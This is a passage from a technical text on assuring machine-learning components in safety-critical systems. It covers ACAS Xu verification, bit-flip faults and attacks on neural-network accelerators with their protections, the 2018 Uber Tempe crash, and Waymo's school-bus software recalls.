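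Christensen and colleagues report that the study covered 304,000 boxes and that its two best designs agreed with the table at rates of 95.4 and 95.8 per cent. These rates are lower than the 99.65 per cent for HCAS, but agreement throughout a box is much harder to achieve than agreement at a point. The stores needed only 162 and 39 kB, while the networks took up about 122 and 218 MB. The study covered only one time value and one pair of aircraft speeds.

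One practical advantage of checking individual points is that developers can do it with the installed program. At the speed measured on the workstation, running all 36.5 million VCAS points would take about half an hour. A store built from those results would include any errors caused by rounding on the aircraft's processor. A proof about boxes needs a margin for rounding instead, because nobody can run every input in a box.

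### When the table is wrong

A safety net reproduces the table's mistakes along with its correct answers. Boniol and colleagues tested the ten *Reluplex* properties on the original tables, and 10 of their 46 checks failed. Every counterexample was an actual table entry. If a network failed one of these properties, an engineer might blame the training, even though the table gives the same answer.

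The properties may be wrong instead. Some were written for a single network, and Boniol and colleagues applied them to whole tables. The tables minimise an expected cost, while the properties describe what engineers consider sensible behaviour, so the two may not match. Where they conflict, someone who understands the encounter has to decide whether the table or the property is right.

Christensen and colleagues argue that complete agreement with the table meets several of EASA's objectives, including the one that requires a limit on how much worse a network performs on new inputs. The grid contains no new inputs, so the difference there is zero. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022) develops patterns for such an argument, based on the work towards ED-324, and applies them to ACAS Xu. These arguments justify replacing the table with a network, but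 they do not establish whether the table itself keeps aircraft apart.

Avoiding a collision also depends on the sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft responds. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) therefore analyses the networks and the moving aircraft together. Even a perfect table cannot prevent every collision, because two aircraft flying head-on may already be too close for any turn to keep them apart.

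### Why cameras are different

Nobody can write a complete table of correct answers for a camera because there are far too many possible images, as Forsberg and colleagues illustrated. A safety net that stored every test image a pedestrian detector gets wrong would not help either, because a camera would almost never produce exactly the same image again.

Formal verification is still possible for networks that process images, but the properties cover much less. An engineer can write "the intruder is more than 8,500 feet away" as a limit on one input, but nobody can write "a pedestrian is visible" that way. Verifiers therefore usually start with an image labelled by a person and check whether small changes to its pixels can alter the network's answer. In one competition benchmark, the winner proved 93 of 100 queries, but the permitted camera movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre,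 and a camera on a moving car shifts much further than that between two frames.

One way around this problem is to add a second network that draws the images. A competition benchmark based on aircraft taxiing uses such a generator, whose inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Verifiers can then treat the generator and the steering network as one network with four inputs, and nine tools answered all 60 queries. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can draw. If it cannot draw the aircraft's afternoon shadow, the proofs leave out a condition in which TaxiNet performed badly. Developers would have to show that the generator's images represent what the real camera will see, without a complete table of correct answers to check them against.

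## Bit errors in the memory of a neural-network accelerator

A proof about a network's outputs holds only while the stored weights match the ones engineers verified. A high-energy particle, such as a neutron from cosmic rays, can strike a chip and change a stored 0 to a 1 or vice versa. Engineers call this a soft error because it changes the data without damaging the hardware. They have protected conventional controllers against such errors for decades, but networks often run on an accelerator, a chip with hundreds or thousands of small units that multiply and add in parallel. The accelerator's size makes some of the usual protections expensive.

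### How one flipped bit changes a weight

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits:

value = ± 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − 127)

A weight of 0.5 equals 1.0 × 2⁻¹, so the computer stores an exponent of 126, which is 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of these bits adds 128 to the exponent.

An 8-bit network stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127 and multiplies it by a fixed step. If the step is 0.01, the weight 0.5 becomes 50, or 00110010 in binary. The first bit counts as −128, so flipping it turns 50 into −78.

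| Format | Flipped bit | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | Lowest mantissa bit | 0.5 | 0.50000006 |
| 32-bit floating point | Highest exponent bit | 0.5 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 8-bit integer | Lowest bit | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 8-bit integer | Highest bit | 0.5 | −0.78 |

In floating point, every number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in the highest exponent bit. Most trained weights are in this range, so flipping that bit makes them enormous. A bit flip in an 8-bit integer weight can only change it to another value within that format's narrow range.

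### How often a flip changes the answer

In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) flipped one random bit at a time in simulated accelerators running four image classifiers. They flipped bits in the registers, which hold a value for one step of the calculation, and in the buffers, which hold values for reuse, but not in the control logic or the main memory. They counted a flip as harmful if it changed the network's top-ranked class.

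In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) simulated the registers of an 8-bit accelerator in more detail. They used three small networks, two for handwritten digits and one for photographs in ten classes. The table gives their result for the most vulnerable register, which is 32 bits wide and adds up the products.

| Study | Network and number format | Place of the fault | Share that changed the answer |
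|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | AlexNet, 32-bit floating point | Registers | 0.38% |
| Li and colleagues | AlexNet, 32-bit fixed point, wide range | Registers | 7.2% |
| Li and colleagues | AlexNet, 32-bit fixed point, narrow range | Registers | 0.03% |
| Li and colleagues | AlexNet, 16-bit fixed point | Weight buffers | 3.2% |
| Li and colleagues | ConvNet, 16-bit fixed point | Weight buffers | 66% |
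| Jonckers and colleagues | Three-layer network, digits, 8-bit | Worst register | 25% |
| Jonckers and colleagues | LeNet, digits, 8-bit | Worst register | 2.5% |
| Jonckers and colleagues | LeNet, photographs, 8-bit | Worst register | 30% |

Many engineers believed that neural networks naturally tolerate faults, and on average this is partly true. Most networks discard negative values and keep only the largest of several neighbouring ones, so many errors disappear before reaching the output. In their retrospective *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) collected measurements for about a dozen networks. In the studies that gave a figure, between 0.09 and 1.6 per cent of faults changed the output.

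But this tolerance depends on the network, the number format and the hardware. Changing only the range of a fixed-point format altered AlexNet's result 240-fold. In ConvNet, which has only five layers, two-thirds of the faults in the weight buffers changed the network's answer. Jonckers and colleagues attribute the twelvefold difference between their two LeNet results to accuracy, which was 98.6 per cent on digits and 70.8 per cent on photographs. When a network only narrowly favours the right class, a small error can change its answer. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not separate the effect of accuracy from that of the task, which also changed. If the explanation is right, hardware faults would do the most harm on difficult images, where a detector is least certain.

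The effect of a bit error also depends on how long it lasts. A flip in a register usually affects one image, whereas a flip in a stored weight affects every image until the computer reloads the weight. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) tested a digit classifier in a neutron beam. The classifier's accuracy stayed stable at about 82 per cent in runs of about 20 minutes, but dropped sharply in two of six runs of about four hours. Because the network, unlike a frozen one, kept learning during the long runs, the result suggests only that short tests can miss rare failures.

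Most injection studies also flip only one bit at a time, which makes hardware faults look milder than they are. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that, in a detailed simulation of a graphics processor, single-bit flips made up a minority of the bit-flip patterns in corrupted results.

### Flips that an attacker chooses

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) compared random bit flips with chosen ones in ResNet-18, an image classifier with 8-bit weights. A hundred random flips lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Thirteen chosen flips, out of 93 million bits, lowered it from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent, equivalent to guessing among 1,000 classes. Choosing these bits relied on knowing the network's weights. An 8-bit format therefore limits the damage from accidents much better than the damage from attacks, and a failure rate from random injection does not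 measure the network's vulnerability to an attacker.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) caused bit flips in the memory of a real graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000, while it ran five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a single weight reduced average accuracy from 71 per cent to about 0.1 per cent in the worst of 50 attempts. Flips in the mantissa had almost no effect. The attacker needed to run programs on the same card, which is harder in a car that accepts only signed software than on a shared server.

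The card's error-correcting memory was switched off in these tests. It would have corrected the single flips, but it takes up 6.5 per cent of the memory and slows ML programs by 3 to 10 per cent. NVIDIA advised its customers to switch it on, and according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, the advice also covered Jetson, the company's line of embedded computers.

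A year later, that advice was no longer sufficient, because *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) got past error correction on the same model of card by producing several bit flips close together. During the attack, the card had an uncorrectable error about once an hour and needed a reset each time, but some triple flips were accepted as valid data. OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, passed on NVIDIA's revised guidance to its members, which is to keep error correction on but not to treat it as a complete defence.

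### Protecting the stored weights

Error-correcting memory adds check bits to each block of data. The usual kind corrects one flipped bit per block and detects two, but may miscorrect three, producing a wrong value. It works unchanged for a neural network because it doesn't depend on what the bits represent. The overhead is moderate in main memory but high in an accelerator's small buffers, which the hardware reads a few bits at a time. A 64-bit block needs 8 check bits (12.5 per cent extra), while a single 16-bit value needs 6 (37.5 per cent).

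One particle can also flip several neighbouring bits. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) assumes, based on earlier measurements, that about a third of strikes do. Chip designers can spread neighbouring cells over different blocks, so that each block has only one error to correct. If they have not, a strike can flip two bits in the same block, which standard error correction can detect but not repair. The system's response to the detected error is then crucial. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) simulated carefully chosen double flips in the weights of driver-assistance networks, and the cars accelerated, left their lanes and collided. A car that switched to a fallback when it detected the error would avoid much of this danger.

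A checksum is a short number calculated from a block of data. It suits a frozen network especially well, because the weights should never change and developers can calculate the correct value before release. Conventional code recalculates the checksum at intervals and reloads the weights from a clean copy if the result differs from that value. SMIRK's pedestrian detector has 7.5 million weights. If each takes 8 bits, a memory that delivers 10 gigabytes a second can supply them all in 0.75 milliseconds, so checking ten times a second would take less than 1 per cent of the memory's time. A checksum can also reveal a triple flip that the memory has wrongly corrected. To protect against an attacker, developers have to keep the reference value where the attacker cannot alter it. The method does not detect errors in the network's calculations, and it does not protect images processed between a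 bit flip and the next check.

Memory partitioning stops one program from writing to another's memory. Cars need it because braking, perception and entertainment software may share a chip (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026, *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*). Partitioning works unchanged against software errors and adds little overhead, but it does not prevent bit errors caused by particles. Access permissions alone would not have stopped GPUHammer either. Lin and colleagues say that physically separating different users' data in the card's memory would have blocked their attack on another user's network. Programs separated this way can no longer share the memory freely.

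### Protecting the calculation

In a lockstep processor, two cores execute the same instructions and a circuit compares their results. This method remains practical for the conventional code around the network, and Andreasyan and colleagues cite a lockstep processor that received ASIL D certification in 2025. It could in principle protect the accelerator too, but duplicating a large accelerator is less practical. The one that Li and colleagues modelled has 1,344 processing units, and a second copy would roughly double its area and energy use. The comparison would also flag many errors that later layers would have removed. On a parallel processor that adds numbers in a varying order, even two fault-free copies can disagree in the last digit.

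One way to limit the extra hardware is to strengthen only the most sensitive registers. Li and colleagues estimate that this could cut the registers' failure rate a hundredfold while increasing their area by 20 to 25 per cent. Another option is to run the network twice on the same accelerator and compare the outputs. This doubles the running time and misses a corrupted weight, because both runs use it.

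A checksum can also cover the arithmetic. In the two-neuron example from the runway-sign classifier, the weights were (3, −1) and (1, −2), and the input (1, 2) gave sums of 1 and −3, which total −2. Adding the weights first gives (4, −3), and applying these to the same input also gives 4 − 6 = −2. If the two totals differ, there is an error in the weights or the multiplication. A layer of 100 neurons needs one extra neuron for this check, which adds about 1 per cent more multiplications. Jonckers and colleagues recommend a low-overhead check of this kind but did not test one. With integers the totals must match exactly, but floating-point arithmetic needs a tolerance for rounding, which lets small errors pass.

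The watchdog, the timer that catches late results, also detects an accelerator that has stopped. It needs no changes to do this and adds almost no overhead. Such stoppages are a real concern. Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues (2026), in *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger*, injected 1.4 million bit flips into the design of a network that filters data in a particle-physics experiment, and looked specifically for deadlocks and late results. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) reports seven interruptions of the operating system during tests in a proton beam, which a watchdog is designed to catch. It also reports one silent fault in which the accelerator produced the same class over and over. A watchdog cannot detect this fault because the answers still arrive, but a few lines of code could raise an alarm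 when the answer never changes.

Power-on tests check for permanent damage, such as a memory cell stuck at 0, before the car or aircraft moves. They need no changes for neural networks, but they lengthen start-up and cannot detect soft errors that occur afterwards. Developers can add a test that runs the network on stored images with known outputs, and repeat it during operation. If the accelerator processes ten images a second, running one test image every second uses a tenth of its capacity. This test can still miss a corrupted weight, as in the two-neuron example, where one input did not reveal the altered weight.

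### Limiting activation ranges

The protection designed for neural networks relies on harmful faults often producing unusually large values. Li and colleagues recorded the lowest and highest activations (the values one layer passes to the next) in each layer during fault-free runs, then widened this range by 10 per cent. In AlexNet's last layer, for instance, the recorded values lay between about −6 and 16. Any value outside the widened range triggers an alarm.

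In tests with 180,000 injected faults, this check caught 92.5 per cent of the harmful ones. The study also reports a precision of 90 per cent, but defines it unusually, as the share of all injected faults that did not cause a needless alarm. If 10 of 1,000 faults were harmful, the check would catch about 9 and also flag about 98 harmless ones. That many false alarms is acceptable if the system responds by processing the image again, but not if it responds by braking.

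Ranger, a later method by some of the same researchers, limits the values to their normal range and continues without recalculating. Li and colleagues report in their review that it made eight networks 3 to 50 times more resilient, with no loss of accuracy and a negligible slowdown. This makes it attractive for accelerators too large to duplicate.

Both methods work best where the number format allows values far larger than the network needs. Li and colleagues excluded two narrow formats and ConvNet, the most vulnerable network, from their tests because faults in them seldom produce conspicuous values. For the same reason, range limits will probably protect 8-bit networks less. The limits also come from sample inputs, so a rare but genuine scene could produce values that exceed them.

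### How the ISO 26262 hardware metrics apply

ISO 26262 sets three numerical targets for random hardware faults at ASIL D. These faults must violate a safety goal fewer than 10 times in a billion hours, or 10 FIT ("failures in time"). Under the single-point fault metric, at least 99 per cent of the hardware's failure rate must come from faults that are harmless or covered by a protection. Under the latent-fault metric, at least 90 per cent of the remaining faults must be harmless, or the system or the driver must notice them before a second fault makes them dangerous. The unnoticed failure of an error-correction circuit is a latent fault, and power-on tests are a good way to find it.

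An accelerator's failure rate can be calculated in the same way as any other chip's. Li and colleagues estimate about 20 flips per megabit of on-chip memory per billion hours. SMIRK's weights would occupy about 60 megabits at 8 bits each, which gives about 1,200 flips. If 1 per cent of them made the network miss a pedestrian, the result would be 12 FIT, more than the whole allowance. The network would tolerate the other 99 per cent, which is exactly the target for the single-point metric, so its natural tolerance could satisfy that metric and still leave the failure rate too high. Error correction that caught 99 per cent of the flips would reduce the rate to 0.12 FIT.

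The 1 per cent figure depends on the weights, so retraining can change it without any change to the chip. Developers who rely on it therefore have to repeat the fault injection for every new version. They could instead treat every flip as dangerous. The safety argument would then still hold after retraining, but the protections would have to catch more than 99.2 per cent of flips, even if nothing else in the chip could fail.

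Published failure rates also need checking. Li and colleagues report 3 FIT for AlexNet's weight buffers, but the buffer sizes they list imply 24 FIT. The factor-of-eight difference suggests that they confused kilobits with kilobytes, either in calculating the rate or in listing the sizes. At 24 FIT, these buffers alone would exceed the allowance for the whole chip.

The metrics cover only hardware failures. When SMIRK's anomaly detector rejected the construction worker, its weights were intact and its arithmetic was correct. Error-correcting memory, checksums and deadline checks would have found no fault. Andreasyan and colleagues note that such perception failures fall under ISO 21448. A radar or a differently trained network might have exposed the error, but a second copy of the same network running in lockstep would have repeated it.

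## Road vehicles in service: the 2018 Tempe crash and later software recalls

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The system reported no sensor or computer faults during the trip. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot enforce safety rules, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

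### From first detection to impact

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted its path from its class and earlier positions. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Class | Predicted path |
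|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
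| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it treated her as a new object and did not use her earlier positions. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later she was too far into the lane for that to work.

Avoiding her now required harder braking than Uber's software allowed. In that situation the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber had added the delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software still could not prevent the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently.

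The operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed several contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

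### Learned classification and written rules

The unstable classification probably came from machine learning. The NTSB does not describe how Uber built the classifier, but developers normally train such software on labelled sensor data. The rules that used the classifier's output look like conventional design decisions. They discarded an object's history when its class changed, assumed that "other" objects stood still, and assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk.

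A reviewer could have questioned each of these rules after seeing it in a diagram. Engineers could also have tested the rules without a neural network, by simulating an object that crosses the road at a steady speed while its label keeps changing. Uber had reason to run such a test because its operators routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them to expect this.

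The NTSB's measurements allow a rough check of whether the discarded history could have predicted the woman's path. She was about 3 metres from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact, and about 6 metres from it, just inside the left through lane, at 3.9 seconds, so she was walking at about 1.8 metres per second. The car's lane began another 4.1 metres away. A straight-line prediction would have put her in it 2.3 seconds later, or 1.6 seconds before impact. The system recorded her partly in the lane at 1.5 seconds.

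The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. It could have stopped by braking at about 2.7 metres per second squared, well under half of Uber's limit of 7. Real position measurements are noisier than this calculation assumes, but the calculation needs only two positions and does not require the object to be classified correctly.

Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's history and accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere. The new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. But it also classified the woman correctly, so the simulation does not separate the effect of the new rules from that of better perception.

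### Emergency braking

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking system, which could have served as an independent backup of the kind used in run-time assurance. Uber disabled it whenever the automated driving system was in control because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not resolve conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo solved both problems after the crash.

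Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. Its brake avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. However, the simulation assumed ideal sensors, and its results are better than the brake's stated limits suggest. The brake could reduce speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian, but a car travelling at 43 mph has to slow by more than 33 mph to hit someone at less than 10 mph.

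Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided more independent evidence by recreating the crash on a closed course at the same speed, with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The factory emergency braking system would very probably have made the crash less severe and might have prevented it.

If Uber had removed only its one-second braking delay, the car would still have hit the woman at more than 30 mph. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her with 1.2 seconds left before impact. Uber's software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so it needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and let braking build up four times as fast. With all three changes, the impact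 speed would have been a little over 20 mph, which is still dangerous but much less likely to kill.

### Operating limits, operators and management

Uber allowed tests at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The case for a lower speed limit is stronger than the case for a ban on night tests. A ban would have kept the car off the road that evening, but the NTSB did not find that darkness caused the misclassification, and radar and lidar do not need daylight. When Uber resumed testing, it limited its cars to 25 mph. At that speed, a car 1.2 seconds from the pedestrian is about 13 metres away, and it would stop in about 11 metres under the revised braking limits.

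An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or reduced its severity. The NTSB calculated that the operator could have stopped in time by braking hard within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site. This estimate is cautious because the car needed only about 22 metres to stop, which would have left her about 2.6 seconds to start braking.

The operator had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds. A camera recorded this, but Uber's supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked hers before the crash. Uber later installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when an operator looks away for several seconds. A chime might have come too late during her last glance, which lasted five seconds. The system would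 have been more useful 23 minutes earlier, when an alert about her longest glance could have led a supervisor to end the trip.

The evidence for safety management is less direct, because nobody can rerun a company's decisions in a simulator. Uber switched off the car's factory-installed automatic emergency braking, restricted emergency braking in its own driving system and, in autumn 2017, removed the second operator from its cars. Each decision made safety depend more on the remaining operator. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, particularly when failures are rare. Uber's test division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager without experience in that work. A risk assessment that considered the three decisions together should have identified the reliance on one person,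 although the company would still have had to act on that finding.

### Repairs that change other answers

Uber's engineers could change the rule about tracking history and then use change-impact analysis to identify which functions relied on that history. In a block diagram, a changed block can affect only the blocks that receive its output, directly or through other blocks. Engineers follow those connections, including shared memory and timing, to decide what to retest.

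Retraining has no such boundary inside the network, because it can change every weight. Suppose that a very simple detector scores objects by two features, how upright they look and how much they flutter:

score = 0.6 × upright + 0.1 × flutter

A hypothetical detector computes a weighted sum of two features, with weights 0.6 and 0.1, and reports a pedestrian when the score exceeds 0.5. It correctly detects a pedestrian with features (1, 0.2), who scores 0.62, but a plastic bag with features (0.8, 1) scores 0.58 and causes a false alarm. One training step on the bag changes the weights to 0.44 and −0.1. The bag's score falls to 0.25, which removes the false alarm, but the pedestrian's score falls to 0.42, so the detector now misses the pedestrian.

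Developers would normally retrain on old examples as well as the new one, which would probably correct this mistake. But retraining could cause new mistakes in cases that neither the training data nor the tests contain. Even with tests, an improvement in one place can worsen performance elsewhere, as happened when TaxiNet had extra training on the runway intersection.

### A school-bus fault introduced by an update

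Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, introduced a fault of this general kind in 2025. It described the fault to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo's software already had a function that kept its cars from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. The function then sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended.

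Waymo does not state whether the changed prediction method was a trained network, so the recall does not prove a retraining failure, but it does show that changing one component can expose a problem in another, unchanged component. A diagram of the whole system should have shown that the priority-vehicle function used the predictions and therefore needed retesting. Engineers can identify this dependency even when they cannot interpret the prediction component.

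| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September | Field monitoring records the first event that Waymo later links to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October | Waymo's engineers find the cause while studying a rise in such events |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
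| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

NHTSA was responding to media reports, according to its notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In the recall filing, Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. It also said it had successfully validated the fix, but it did not describe the test scenarios, the number of runs or the criteria for passing.

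In January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four more violations in Austin, Texas, since the November update. NHTSA later opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents under review occurred after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

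Several causes can produce the same violation, so these incidents do not prove that the original fault returned. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to preliminary NTSB findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Correcting the priority-vehicle function could not have prevented this violation. As in Tempe, the design relied on a human backup who made a mistake.

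### Testing and releasing an update

A regression set is a collection of earlier tests that developers rerun after every change. For a retrained network, they should compare individual answers as well as the total score. If the old network passes 9,900 of 10,000 tests and the new one passes 9,920, the new one may have corrected 80 errors and introduced 60 others. The higher score does not justify releasing the new network if some of those 60 errors involve pedestrians at close range.

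The test set should include accidents and near misses, with variations of each. A useful school-bus test would vary how long the bus waits, where the car stops and what the surrounding traffic does, so that developers do not just train the software to pass one recorded scene. They also need tests that nobody has used for tuning.

In a staged release, developers install the update in a few vehicles first and extend it to more if monitoring finds no problem. They can also run the new network in shadow mode, where it processes live sensor data but does not control the car. Shadow mode shows where the new network would have acted differently, but not how other drivers would have reacted.

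A short staged release cannot reveal rare faults. Waymo reports thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If the figure is 5,000, and the 12 citations over about seven weeks represent every failure, the failure rate was about one in 2,900. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a fix had improved on that rate would take about 8,700 encounters without a failure, or nearly two weeks with the whole fleet updated. Showing a tenfold improvement would take about four months. Waymo's rollout lasted 12 days, so most of the evidence about its fix could come only from monitoring afterwards.

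Field monitoring also has to catch failures that the car does not detect. A car that wrongly classifies a school bus as inactive may record an uneventful trip. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Austin's school district documented 23 violations using cameras on its buses, which provided a record independent of the cars.

Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, is quick if the vehicle keeps a signed copy, but the old version's faults return with it, and it may not work with newer maps or software. Waymo chose to write a new fix, and 44 days passed between the first known event and the first installation. Its filing does not explain why it did not return to the release before 20 August.

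A company can also restrict where or when its vehicles drive until a fix is ready. Austin's school district says it asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Waymo did impose restrictions in two later recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo changed its operations on 20 April 2026, the same day one of its cars encountered an impassable flooded road. In the other recall, Waymo's cars could enter closed freeway construction zones at speed, and the company restricted freeway driving while it developed new software, according to NHTSA. Such limits are especially useful for a neural network because they can take effect before anyone understands the fault or retrains the network.

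Regression testing, change-impact analysis and version control are established practice for conventional safety software. ISO 21448 includes field monitoring, and companies have long used staged releases and rollback for internet services. Regulators and developers have not agreed on how many old cases a retrained network must pass, or whether a large improvement in one group of cases can justify a small decline in another.

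### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers settle some of these questions with it before release. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, their likely benefits and risks, and the methods and acceptance limits it will use to test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

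For example, a plan for software that detects fractures might allow retraining on images from a new X-ray machine if the network still finds a specified share of fractures in every age group. It would not allow the manufacturer to add tumour detection. The FDA's approach prevents a manufacturer from choosing the pass mark after seeing the results, but it does not make the effects of retraining traceable.

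US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not normally approve software before release. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate safety assessments from companies testing automated vehicles. Only 16 companies had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 held permits to test in California. A change plan for Waymo's cars could have required new school-bus tests after any change to the prediction software. Those tests would have caught the August fault only if they kept the car waiting long enough for the priority-vehicle function to intervene.
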